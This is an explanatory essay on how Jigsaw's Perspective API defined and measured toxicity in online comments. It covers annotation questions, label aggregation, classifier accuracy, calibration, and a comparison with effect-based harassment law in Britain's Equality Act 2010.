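# Toxicity in online comments as an effect on readers: the Perspective API definition, its rivals and its consequences

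## How online comments came to be scored for toxicity

Perspective API is a free web service that scores text from 0 to 1 by estimating how likely a reader is to find it toxic. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another, so a newspaper's comment system can send in a comment and get a score back. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the service in February 2017 to help news sites and forums deal with abusive comments. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and it became researchers' standard tool for measuring toxicity, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues. It will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw defined "toxic" more narrowly than in everyday speech, based on a comment's effect on its readers.

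### Why publishers wanted help from machines

Comment moderation means deciding which comments a site publishes, hides or deletes, and who may keep posting. United States law leaves these decisions mostly to the sites. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields them from liability for what their users write, even if they moderate. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, a detailed study of Perspective, Rieder and Skop (2021) point out that moderation can look like exclusion, because it removes some people's speech, or like inclusion, because without it abuse silences other people.

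For a long time, sites relied on hired moderators and on users who reported bad posts. This is slow and expensive. A team at the New York Times read every comment before it appeared, about 11,000 a day, so the paper could open comments on only about 10 percent of its articles. *Can Artificial Intelligence Silence Internet Trolls?* (Roberts, 2017) lists NPR and Reuters among the sites that had dropped comments altogether. Reading abuse all day can also do moderators serious psychological harm.

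Lists of banned words already provided a crude kind of automation. Patrick O'Keefe, who runs online communities and hosts a podcast about them, had used one for about twelve years. His version warned people before they posted if their comment contained a banned word, and by his rough estimate removals for profanity fell by more than 90 percent. He described it in Community Signal's *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities*, an interview with Perspective's product manager, Cj Adams. O'Keefe's forum was small, and he admitted that some harmless words, such as "assistant", contain bad ones. Roberts gave the example of "Life's a bitch", an innocuous use of a word that is also a slur. And no list can catch an insult that uses only ordinary words. Publishers needed a tool that could assess whole comments and process thousands of them a day.

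### From Gamergate to Perspective

Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas, a self-described "think/do tank" under Jared Cohen, who had worked at the US State Department. It took its present name in 2016. Much of its work was in security, including Project Shield, which Adams had earlier led. Project Shield is a free service that protects news sites from denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a site with junk traffic until it goes down. Lucas Dixon, Jigsaw's chief research scientist, compared trolls to these attacks when he talked to Roberts, saying that they flood a comment section "so that no one else can have a word". If the comparison is right, trolls do hurt people's feelings, but the main damage they do is to keep others from speaking.

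Rieder and Skop trace the project to a conversation between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the world of video games. The staff heard about relentless attempts to silence these women and concluded, as they would repeat for years, that abuse and harassment keep people from speaking or make them "give up on conversations entirely". Adams dates the project to about 2015, when it was a research project called Conversation AI.

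Jigsaw supported the diagnosis with a Pew Research Center survey in which 27 percent of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. The figure matters for what came later because these people were bystanders. The survey relied on what people remembered and were willing to report, so it supports the diagnosis but does not measure how many people a given comment drives away.

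The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, was a partner with a similar worry. Wikipedia's volunteer editors coordinate their work on discussion pages attached to every article and user. The Signpost (2016), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that foundation staff discussed harassment together with the flatlining number of editors when they presented the joint project in the summer of 2016. In a 2015 survey by the foundation, about 38 percent of the editors who answered had experienced harassment, and more than half of those felt less motivated to contribute afterwards. The survey was opt-in, so editors with a bad experience may have been more likely to fill it in. Still, the results fit the same pattern of people contributing less after abuse.

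The collaboration started in early 2016 and studied personal attacks first, because they are easy to recognise. Perspective later used the same basic method. The team collected 100,000 comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages and paid about 4,000 crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for money, to judge them, with ten judging each comment. They then trained a program on the million or so judgements. In tests, the program spotted attacks better than the combined judgement of three crowdworkers. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) could therefore apply it to 63 million discussion comments, far more than anyone could pay people to read. They found that only 18 percent of attacks led to a warning or a block for the attacker.

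Google also had a business reason to care. Dixon told Rieder and Skop that "a healthy internet is a good internet for Google", since everyone might otherwise move to closed platforms. This helps to explain why a company would give such a service away, though it doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

Perspective went public in February 2017. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, opened by describing a conversation with friends about the morning's news in which someone shouts in your face or calls you a nasty name every time you speak. It continued, "You'd probably leave the conversation."

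### The definition

*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Jigsaw's Perspective API, defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to ..." In 2017 the wording was "likely to make you leave", according to a Motherboard article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Other versions use "people" instead of "someone" or "you".

Jigsaw was concerned that abuse drives people out of conversations, so it defined toxic comments as those likely to have that effect. A different concern would have led to a different definition. A lawyer worried about incitement would ask what a comment urges people to do, and a school worried about bullying might ask who keeps picking on whom.

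In the Community Signal interview, Adams also said that the tool was meant to address how people discuss things, regardless of topic. Jigsaw called this principle topic neutrality. A site that wanted to ban all talk of politics would have to do so another way.

### One comment, from annotator to threshold

Turning a definition into a number takes several steps, each with its own vocabulary. An ordinary comment, "haha you guys are a bunch of losers," can illustrate them. It comes from the archive of Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the plugin shut down, its makers opened the archive to researchers, and Jigsaw had crowdworkers judge the comments.

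Those crowdworkers, called annotators, each read a comment and say whether it is toxic and whether it is something narrower, such as an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Perspective scores several of these narrower properties, called sub-attributes, separately. The annotators of this archive saw each comment by itself, without the one it was replying to.

The annotators' answers are combined into a label, which in the Civil Comments data is the fraction who said yes, according to the documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. In Hugging Face's copy of the data, *civil comments*, the "losers" comment has a toxicity label of 0.893617 and an insult label of 0.87234. Those decimals would result if 47 people judged the comment, with 42 calling it toxic and 41 calling it an insult.

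A classifier is a program that learns from many such labelled comments, without hand-written rules, to predict the labels of comments it has never seen. It picks up statistical patterns that connect a comment's words with the annotators' answers, so it is, as Adams put it, "only as right as whatever the data was that it was trained on".

The classifier gives each new comment a toxicity score. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic. The score therefore estimates how many readers would call a comment toxic, not how bad the comment is. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a vicious one that half the readers miss.

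To act on toxicity scores, a site needs a threshold above which a comment counts as too toxic. Talk, a comment system for newsrooms, had a default threshold of 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Suppose the classifier gives the "losers" comment 0.85. On a site with Talk's default, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scores above 0.8, it stays off the page until a human moderator accepts it. On a site with a threshold of 0.9, the original comment appears at once. Jigsaw let its users choose the threshold, though Conversation AI advised them not to let the software moderate by itself, because it made too many errors.

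In the social sciences, a construct is the explicitly defined concept that a measurement is supposed to capture, and an operationalisation is the procedure for capturing it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives an example from hiring. An employer wants to measure the quality of employees (the construct), which nobody can observe directly, and so uses their average salary over the past three years (the operationalisation). Because women and minorities have often earned less for the same work, the employer will rate them as worse employees, an error that comes entirely from the mismatch between salary and quality.

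In Perspective, the construct is toxicity as Jigsaw defined it. The operationalisation is the procedure that turns this definition into a score. It consists of the question annotators answer (worded slightly differently from the published definition), the choice of annotators, the method of combining their answers, and the classifier. A criticism of the definition does not necessarily apply to the procedure, or vice versa.

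### Four things a definition can point to

Take the "losers" comment again, and ask what could make it harmful.

One way to judge the comment is by what its author meant. The "haha" might be contempt, or it might be ribbing among people who know each other well. By that standard, only the contemptuous version is a problem, even though the wording is identical.

Another is directedness, or whom the comment is aimed at. "You guys" refers to other people in the discussion. The same sneer at a football team would be aimed at a third party who will probably never read it. Definitions of hate speech usually depend on the target. Hartmann and colleagues describe it as speech that targets people for a protected characteristic, such as their religion, and by that definition the "losers" comment is clearly not hate speech. The New York Times's moderators had separate tags for attacks on an article's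 author and attacks on a fellow commenter long before anyone trained a classifier on them.

A third possibility is to judge a comment by its vocabulary, as O'Keefe did with a list of banned words. "Losers" is not a swear word, and the comment is labeled zero for obscenity, so anyone using this method alone would allow it.

Finally, a comment can be judged by its effect on readers, such as whether they feel insulted, decide not to reply, or close the page. Whether the author was joking matters only if readers can tell. A bystander who leaves matters as much as the person under attack, and a comment with no rude words can still count as toxic.

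In practice, people mix these criteria. Rieder and Skop describe the speech that moderators increasingly worry about as expressions "meant to distress, insult, or annoy participants", often directed at minority groups, which combines intent and target. Perspective's sub-attributes are also mixed, since profanity is a matter of language and an identity attack needs a target.

The main toxicity definition rests mostly on a comment's effect on readers. "Likely to make someone leave a discussion" is a prediction about readers, but "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" also describes the comment itself. Those three adjectives describe different kinds of things, since a comment can be unreasonable but polite. Taken literally, the definition requires both parts, so a rude comment that everyone laughs off would not be toxic, and neither would a polite, sensible one that made half the readers leave.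 Adams put it more loosely in the interview, as a comment that is rude, disrespectful "or otherwise likely to make you leave a conversation". The word "otherwise" makes driving readers away the general idea and rudeness one way of doing it.

Neither version depends on the author's purpose or the target's identity. Jigsaw had the opinions of about 47 people who were paid to read the "losers" comment, but nobody checked whether any reader had left the discussion.

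## How crowdworkers' answers become a toxicity score

The toxicity question, which asks about leaving a discussion, belongs to *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a second set of labels that the *Ex Machina* project released beside its 2017 conference paper (Wulczyn and colleagues). Annotators for *Ex Machina* itself judged whether comments contained a personal attack or harassment, and were not asked that question. Several researchers still trace Perspective's toxicity labels to *Ex Machina*, perhaps because the release page for the toxicity labels refers readers to the project's research paper for how the data was collected. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) compared the accuracy of its toxicity classifiers with the figures in *Ex Machina* as if both teams had used the same labels.

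You can usually tell from the words alone whether "you suck" attacks somebody, but whether it would drive somebody away depends on who is reading. The team still collected answers to both questions in much the same way, and *Ex Machina* gives the fullest public account of the method. Its numbers are the best place to start, though they are about attacks rather than whether a comment would drive readers away.

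### Collecting the answers

Wulczyn and colleagues began with a random sample of 37,611 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A majority of annotators saw an attack in only 0.9 percent of them, or about 340 comments, which was too few to teach a classifier the many ways people insult each other. So the team added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9 percent were judged to be attacks. The combined set had 115,737 comments, of which 11.7 percent were attacks. This is a sensible way to gather examples, but it means that the classifier learned from data in which attacks were about thirteen times as common as in the random sample.

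The annotators worked through the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower. They first had to pass a test of ten questions with known answers, and Crowdflower hid more test questions in the work, at a rate of one in ten. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 70 percent had to stop, which removed roughly the worst 2 percent of annotators.

The annotators could tick several boxes: one for attacks on the recipient of the message ("you suck"), one for attacks on a third party ("Bob sucks"), one for attacks that the comment merely reported or quoted ("Bob said Henri sucks"), one for other kinds of attack, and one for no attack at all. The team used only whether the annotator had seen an attack, although it had also collected answers about whom the attack was directed at, which matters a good deal to some rival definitions of abuse.

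The team had tried several phrasings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. This is a reasonable way to get consistent answers, but the chosen question may not be the most important one, because people also agree more when a question is easy.

To measure agreement in the full data, the team used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much annotators disagree about the same comments. Dₑ is how much they would disagree if someone assigned all their answers to comments at random. Alpha is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

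The correction for chance matters because most comments are harmless. Suppose annotators answer "attack" 12 percent of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would still agree on 79 percent of comments, even though their answers had nothing to do with what the comments said. The team's alpha was 0.45, which in this example would correspond to agreement on about 88 percent of comments, with a little over half the disagreement expected by chance.

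Wulczyn and colleagues considered an agreement score of 0.45 in line with other crowdsourced studies of abuse. They thought many comments may have no single right answer, because different people judge the same words differently, so the remaining disagreement need not come from careless workers. This view shaped how they built the labels.

### The toxicity question and its changing words

For the toxicity labels, Crowdflower workers had to "rate the toxicity of this comment" on a five-point scale, which Binns and colleagues reproduce. A "toxic" comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". A "very toxic" comment was very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, and "very likely" to make you leave. The midpoint was "neither". "Healthy" and "very healthy" comments were civil or helpful and would make you want to continue the discussion.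 The dataset has about 160,000 comments with around ten annotators each, according to *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019).

Jigsaw later changed the question. Rieder and Skop quote instructions in which the person who might leave is no longer "you" but "a user", who might also "give up on sharing their perspective". The scale now had four points, from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Jigsaw used it for Civil Comments as well, where the options were "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", according to Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Their own definition speaks of making "someone want to leave a conversation". And a Jigsaw team used "people" in a later task, with answers coded from −2 to 1 and an "Unsure" option, as Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*

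Whether the question says "you" or "a user" changes what annotators have to work out. With "you", they report how they think they would react. If seven in ten say they would leave the discussion, the label estimates what share of similar people would leave. With "a user", they have to guess how a stranger would react, and an annotator who isn't easily upset may call a comment toxic because other people are more sensitive.

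The word "someone" is even vaguer. If each of 200 readers has a 1 percent chance of leaving because of a comment, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Read literally, the definition would make that comment toxic, even though about 99 percent of its readers would stay. Most annotators probably don't read "someone" so literally, but then their labels depend on how many departures each of them has in mind, and the instructions don't specify a number.

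The new scale also replaced "Neither", which meant that the comment was neutral, with "Hard to Say", which meant that the annotator was unsure. It dropped the healthy half of the old scale, so annotators could no longer record that a comment would make them want to stay in the discussion.

There is something odd about test questions for a task like this. Crowdworkers can be wrong about whether "Bob sucks" is an attack on Bob. It is harder to see how they can be wrong about whether a comment would make *them* leave. Yet Rieder and Skop report that toxicity annotators, too, had to pass a test on examples with "correct" answers. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, candidates needed at least 75 percent on 50 screening questions and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. Screening keeps out people who click at random. It also teaches the others what Jigsaw considers toxic, so their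 answers are partly personal reactions and partly applications of a house rule. (Who these people are, and whether their reactions resemble other readers', is a separate problem.)

Like the Civil Comments annotators, those who judged the Wikipedia comments saw each comment without the surrounding discussion, even though they were asked to imagine leaving a discussion. An annotator who read "That's exactly what I'd expect from you" would have to guess the context to decide whether the remark was affectionate or contemptuous.

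Jigsaw's public definition leaves room for even trained annotators to disagree widely about what is toxic. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) gave five annotators only the "you" version of that definition and 1,000 tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 British general election. All five had spent at least six weeks annotating hateful content for other projects and received further training for this study. One found 12 toxic tweets, while another found 103. Agreement among the five, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.37.

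Annotators agreed somewhat more on the toxicity labels for Wikipedia comments. Binns and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.494 among male annotators and 0.468 among female ones, close to the 0.45 for personal attacks. So people agreed about as well on a comment's likely effect as on whether it was an attack. This is mildly encouraging for Jigsaw's approach, although people may have treated the two questions as the same and looked for insults both times.

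Jigsaw's question will stay in use after Perspective closes, when researchers are likely to measure toxicity with large language models instead. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, put the four-level version of the question, worded with "someone", to such models. Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22 percent of Civil Comments posts toxic, compared with 7.6 percent by the human annotators' votes.

### From ten answers to one label

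Suppose that seven of ten annotators say a comment is an attack. A classifier needs a single label to learn from. The two obvious choices are the majority label, which is 1 for "attack", and the share of annotators who said "attack", which is 0.7 and shows that some disagreed.

Wulczyn and colleagues tried both majority labels and the share of crowdworkers who considered a comment an attack. They argued for shares because a comment everyone considers an attack is probably different from one that only 60 percent do, and both would get the same majority label.

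The choice affects what the classifier tries to do. It learns by adjusting its predictions to reduce a penalty, the loss. The team's loss was the cross-entropy:

H(y, ŷ) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

Here y is the label, ŷ is the prediction, and the sum runs over the two possible answers, "not an attack" and "attack". Write p for the predicted probability of "attack". For our comment with seven votes in ten, the share label gives a loss of

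−0.3 log(1 − p) − 0.7 log p

and the majority label gives a loss of

−log p

The first of these is smallest where 0.3/(1 − p) = 0.7/p, which is at p = 0.7. The second keeps shrinking as p approaches 1. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

| Prediction p | Loss with the share label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
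| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.010 |

So the share label penalises a classifier for being surer than the annotators were, and the majority label rewards it.

A real classifier has to give similar scores to comments with similar features, so it can't fit each comment separately. If it is trained on share labels, its score therefore estimates the fraction of annotators who would see an attack. If it is trained on majority labels, the score estimates the chance that most annotators would. For example, if each of ten annotators has a 70 percent chance of seeing an attack in a comment, a perfect classifier trained on share labels would give the comment 0.7. One trained on majority labels would give it about 0.85, which is the chance that at least six of the ten say yes.

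Researchers also define "majority" differently. Yue counted a Civil Comments post as toxic if at least half of its annotators said so. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) also starts from the published shares and converts them to the majority view. For the Wikipedia toxicity data, *Towards non-toxic landscapes* counts a comment as toxic if more annotators chose the two toxic options than the two healthy ones and at least three chose a toxic one. A comment that three people call toxic, two call healthy and five call neither is toxic by this last rule but not by an ordinary majority, and its share label is 0.3.

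The number of annotators also matters. The "losers" comment had about 47, which was unusual. Two thirds of the Civil Comments posts in Yue's data had just four, so the share calling a post toxic could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose 30 percent of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic. If four are drawn at random, there is a 35 percent chance that at least half will do so, which is enough to label it toxic. With ten, the chance falls to 15 percent. Some of the labels that researchers treat as the truth therefore depend on which annotators happened to be chosen.

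### Testing the classifier against more annotators

The simple classifiers in *Ex Machina* broke each comment into short runs of words or characters and learned how strongly each run was associated with the answer "attack". Runs of characters worked better, probably because a misspelled word still shares some of them with the correct spelling, as "idiiot" shares "idi" and "iot" with "idiot". Some classifiers used logistic regression, which adds up weights for all the runs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Others used a small neural network. Perspective later moved to larger neural networks and word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists.

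Wulczyn and colleagues evaluated the classifiers with two measures. The first, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen non-attack, where a comment counts as an attack if a majority of annotators called it one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent. The second, Spearman's rank correlation, measures how closely the classifier's ranking of comments matches their ranking by the share of annotators who saw an attack.

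Training on share labels improved both measures for every type of classifier. The best one, a neural network using runs of characters, went from an AUC of 95.90 percent to 96.59 percent and from a Spearman correlation of 58.77 percent to 68.17 percent. The gain in Spearman correlation is unsurprising, since the classifier had now been trained on the shares it was supposed to rank. The gain in AUC is more interesting, because it means that knowing how large each majority was helps predict what the majority thinks. But the AUC gains were small, from 0.06 to 0.93 percentage points depending on the classifier.

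Is an AUC of 96 percent good? To find out, the team had 8,000 further comments labelled twenty times each. For every comment, they took ten of the answers as the truth and used some of the other ten to predict it. This shows how well people do at the classifier's job:

| Predictor | AUC (%) | Spearman (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 annotator | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| 3 annotators | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| 5 annotators | 97.13 | 68.27 |
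| 10 annotators | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Classifier | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The classifier in this comparison was the best logistic regression, not the neural network. It beat three annotators on both measures, a good result for such a simple model. It matched five annotators on AUC but fell short of them on the Spearman correlation, so it is fair to say that it performed as well as about three.

However, the test uses the answers of ten more crowdworkers as the truth. If crowdworkers as a group miss a kind of insult that Wikipedia's editors recognise at once, the test doesn't penalise a classifier that misses it too. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about their annotators, and wrote that these workers' idea of a personal attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's.

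A classifier with a high AUC can also make many mistakes when attacks are rare. To count attacks, the team chose a threshold of 0.425, at which the number of false alarms equalled the number of missed attacks. At that threshold the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.34 percent of harmless comments. But harmless comments so outnumber attacks on Wikipedia that 37 percent of the comments it flagged were false alarms. The threshold works for estimating how common attacks are, because the errors balance, but it would be much less suitable for judging individual comments.

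### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

Jigsaw's public definition, read literally, requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to have an effect on readers. The labelling instructions that Rieder and Skop quote require only one of the two, because they count a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues argue that because of this "or", Perspective was trained on labels that don't match the definition its users were given.

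Suppose ten annotators are shown this comment under an article about public transport: "Another expert who can't read a bus timetable." Each considers whether it is rude and whether it would make a user leave the discussion.

| Annotators | Rude? | Would make a user leave? | Toxic if both are required | Toxic if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
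| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| **Share label** | | | **0.2** | **0.8** |

The annotators hold the same opinions in both cases, but switching from "and" to "or" changes the majority label from 0 to 1. The comment looks harmless with "and", but with "or" it is about as toxic as "You are an idiot" in Jigsaw's example.

In this example, only three of the ten annotators think that anyone would leave. Most of the 0.8 comes from people who find the comment rude but expect everyone to stay. Because the instructions say "or", rudeness is enough by itself for a comment to count as toxic, and an annotator can rate every comment without considering whether readers would leave. This is the most damaging part of the mismatch, because the effect on readers was what set Jigsaw's definition apart.

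Hartmann and colleagues' criticism applies only to the later instructions, which introduced the "or". The first toxicity question, used for the Wikipedia labels, described a toxic comment as a rude one "that is" somewhat likely to make you leave, which matches the public definition except for the weaker "somewhat". Jigsaw also did not hide the "or". *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023) reproduces Jigsaw's published definition of severe toxicity, the attribute for very hateful comments, which includes the words "or otherwise very likely to make a user leave". Conversation AI's research page likewise describes the toxicity score as a comment's similarity to those that people have called "toxic" or likely to make them leave. Jigsaw seems to have used the two versions interchangeably, perhaps because its staff thought that rude comments and comments that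 drive people away were mostly the same.

If annotators also believed that rudeness always drives people away, the mismatch did little harm, because they would have given the same answer to either version of the question. But the labels don't show how many annotators believed this, because each gave one answer to a question that asked two things. Jigsaw could easily have added a separate question about whether a comment would make people leave, since it was already asking the same workers separate yes-or-no questions about insults, threats and profanity.

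### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. Researchers have adopted this interpretation. For example, *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains the scores in its study of Twitter and Reddit the same way.

A good classifier trained on the share of annotators who called each comment toxic would predict that share, but Jigsaw altered its classifier's output. According to Vidgen and colleagues, it adjusted the scores by isotonic regression, which stretches or squeezes a scale without changing the order of the items on it. They understood Jigsaw's main aim to be keeping 0.8 a useful threshold whenever it updated the model. Hartmann and colleagues add, from Jigsaw's technical documentation, that the adjustment used a set of comments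 of which half were toxic. They conclude that the score doesn't correspond to annotator agreement or any other real-world quantity.

The objection is that scores calibrated on a set in which half the comments are toxic will be too high almost everywhere else. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of what it predicts, so that 70 percent of the comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic.

Some arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose that in the balanced set, seven out of ten comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic. Since the set has equal numbers of both kinds, a toxic comment must be 7/3 times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. Now move to a news site. In the Civil Comments data, Borkan and colleagues found that 8 percent of comments were toxic. If the site's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, the chance that a comment with a score of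 0.7 is toxic is

(0.08 × 7) / (0.08 × 7 + 0.92 × 3) ≈ 0.17

That is one in six, instead of seven in ten.

Vidgen and colleagues tested the calibration on their election tweets. They took 50 tweets from each small band of scores across the scale and compared the scores with the majority verdict of their five annotators. Around a score of 0.7, the probability that a tweet was toxic was about 0.2. This is close to the result of the arithmetic, but the match may be partly luck, since nobody knows what share of all the tweets was toxic.

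The majority verdict ignores annotators who were outvoted, but that can't explain a gap this large. If the five annotators had cast "toxic" votes 70 percent of the time on these tweets, a majority of them would have called at least half of the tweets toxic, however the votes fell. Each annotator's own rate of "toxic" votes was also well below Perspective's scores. A better explanation is that people who have read hateful tweets for weeks may no longer be easily shocked, and that tweets at politicians differ from comments on news sites. So the 0.2 figure can't be applied elsewhere. But the error has also turned up with other people. When Perspective rated content 90 percent likely to be toxic, only 50 percent of the participants in *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* agreed.

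Perspective was much better at ranking the tweets. Its AUC was 0.899, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. Ranking is enough for a moderator who wants to read the worst comments first. Calibration matters to people who treat the scores as quantities, for instance by adding them up to estimate how much abuse a politician receives. Vidgen and colleagues point out that 50 tweets with a true probability of 0.2 should include about ten toxic ones. If each has a raw score of 0.7, adding the scores gives an estimate of 35.

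The team corrected this by fitting a curve that converts Perspective's scores into probabilities for its own tweets. On tweets it had held back for testing, the average squared error fell from 0.25, the error from answering 0.5 every time, to 0.06. The correction required 1,000 tweets and five people to read them, and a researcher with a different kind of text would have to repeat this work.

Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.7 would only predict that about 70% of annotators would label the comment toxic. It would not measure how many readers would leave the discussion, because annotators only guess whether a reader would leave, and they are paid to go on to the next comment whatever they answer.

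Wulczyn and colleagues tested the last of these steps thoroughly, at least for personal attacks, and found that it worked well. But nothing in the procedure tests whether crowdworkers guess correctly what drives people away. If they overestimate how often a swear word does, hiring more of them won't correct the error, and a better classifier will reproduce it more accurately.

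## The case for defining toxicity by its effect on readers

Jigsaw had good reasons for wanting to measure whether comments drive people out of a discussion. Crowdworkers may be poor judges of this effect, but that is a reason to measure it better.

### Keeping people in the conversation

Jigsaw defined toxicity by its effect on readers mainly because of its goal for online discussion. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, set out to increase "participation, quality, and empathy" in that discussion. Conversation AI gave its mission in a slide deck as "Protect voices in conversation", and the Perspective API home page added that abuse forces "already marginalized people offline". If the harm is that people stop taking part, then a measure of toxicity should track loss of participation, and other faults in a comment matter only to the extent that they cause it.

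Closing a comment section removes every insult, so it would be a complete success if judged only by the number of insults. A measure of participation would show that the site had also lost its discussion. Many sites did close their comment sections, but publishers wanted discussion and told Google that closing them wasn't the right solution.

Readers are also easier to ask than authors. If Jigsaw had defined toxicity as malice, it would have had to find out what each writer intended before it could label the Wikipedia comments. Many had written years earlier under a pseudonym, and the malicious ones would have had good reason to say they were joking. An annotator who is asked whether a comment would make her leave a discussion only has to report her own reaction, which she knows better than anyone else does. This advantage disappears if the question is about "a user" instead of "you".

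A definition based on effect also counts harm that nobody intended. A forum regular who greets newcomers with "Did you even read the article?" may believe that he is keeping up standards. If half the newcomers never come back, the forum has lost them whatever he believed. His intentions matter when a moderator decides whether he deserves a ban or a quiet word, but that is a separate question from whether his comments are toxic.

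The definition also favours no topic or viewpoint, so a forum for hunters and a forum for vegans could use the same classifier. Each could set its own threshold, or let its readers choose one, as Fortune (2017) reported at the launch. Jigsaw could therefore supply a measurement and leave the rules to others. But a threshold doesn't let a site choose which kinds of toxicity to accept. If a cheerful comment full of swearing scores 0.85 and a sneering one scores 0.6, a site that wants to allow swearing but not sneering cannot find a threshold that hides only the second comment.

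The goal of participation is also why "toxicity" suited Jigsaw better than "hate speech" or "abuse". Most definitions of hate speech require a target with a protected characteristic. In Conversation AI's slides, "Shut up. You're an idiot!" scores 0.9 for toxicity but only 0.2 for an attack on identity. A hate speech score would miss this comment, though its target might still leave the discussion. "Abuse" does cover insults, but calling a comment abuse accuses its writer of mistreating somebody, which raises questions about intent. Jigsaw didn't keep the words strictly separate, and it blamed "abuse and toxicity" together in its slides.

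Risch (2023), in the book chapter *Toxicity*, also sees advantages in the term, although its exact meaning depends on the platform. He pairs toxic comments with "engaging" ones, which sites should encourage. Hate speech has no such obvious opposite, but the pairing makes sense when toxicity is defined by its effect, because a comment can draw readers in as well as drive them out.

### "Purpose or effect" in British law

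British law also defines harassment partly by its effect. Section 26 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers unwanted sexual conduct and unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. Such conduct is harassment if it has the "purpose or effect" of violating a person's dignity or creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them.

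A remark can be harassment because of its effect alone. In *Richmond Pharmacology v Dhaliwal* (2009), a case under an earlier statute, an employer had spoken to an employee of Indian origin about the possibility of her being "married off in India". The appeal judges upheld a finding that the remark was harassment because it had the effect of violating her dignity. Bystanders may also have a claim. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give the example of a white worker who sees someone racially abuse a black colleague, and who could also claim if the language creates an offensive environment for her.

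The Act is a good precedent for counting effects, but it also takes purpose into account, so it doesn't support ignoring intentions. Under the Act, a deliberate attempt to humiliate someone can be harassment even if the victim laughs it off. Jigsaw's definition, read literally, excludes such an attempt if it is unlikely to make anyone leave.

Not every effect counts. A tribunal must consider the complainant's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. Ludlow's *S. 26 Harassment* describes a case in which the claimant argued that reasonableness was only one factor and should not settle the matter. The judge rejected this argument, so a claimant who sincerely felt humiliated can still lose if it was not reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

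Salter and Bryden (2013), in *No hard feelings*, describe a growing body of cases that put an "objective gloss" on the law. They discuss a newspaper editor who was waiting for a story and shouted across the office to ask what was happening to the "f*****g Pope". A Catholic colleague might well be offended, but it is a separate question whether they could reasonably feel that the swearing had violated their dignity.

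Jigsaw's definition would gain from a reasonableness test. Suppose a man mentions on a gardening forum that he and his husband grow roses, and three readers in ten dislike gay people enough to leave. Because Jigsaw's later instructions use "or", three in ten annotators could honestly call the comment toxic, and the label would be 0.3. A reasonableness test would bring it close to 0, because prejudice is not a good reason to leave. The published definition also protects against this by using "and", since his comment isn't rude.

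The Act's guard is better than Jigsaw's, however, because "reasonable" describes the reaction, while Jigsaw's adjectives describe the comment. An annotator might decide that "Where are you really from?" isn't rude, since it is politely worded, but someone who has heard it every week for years could still reasonably leave.

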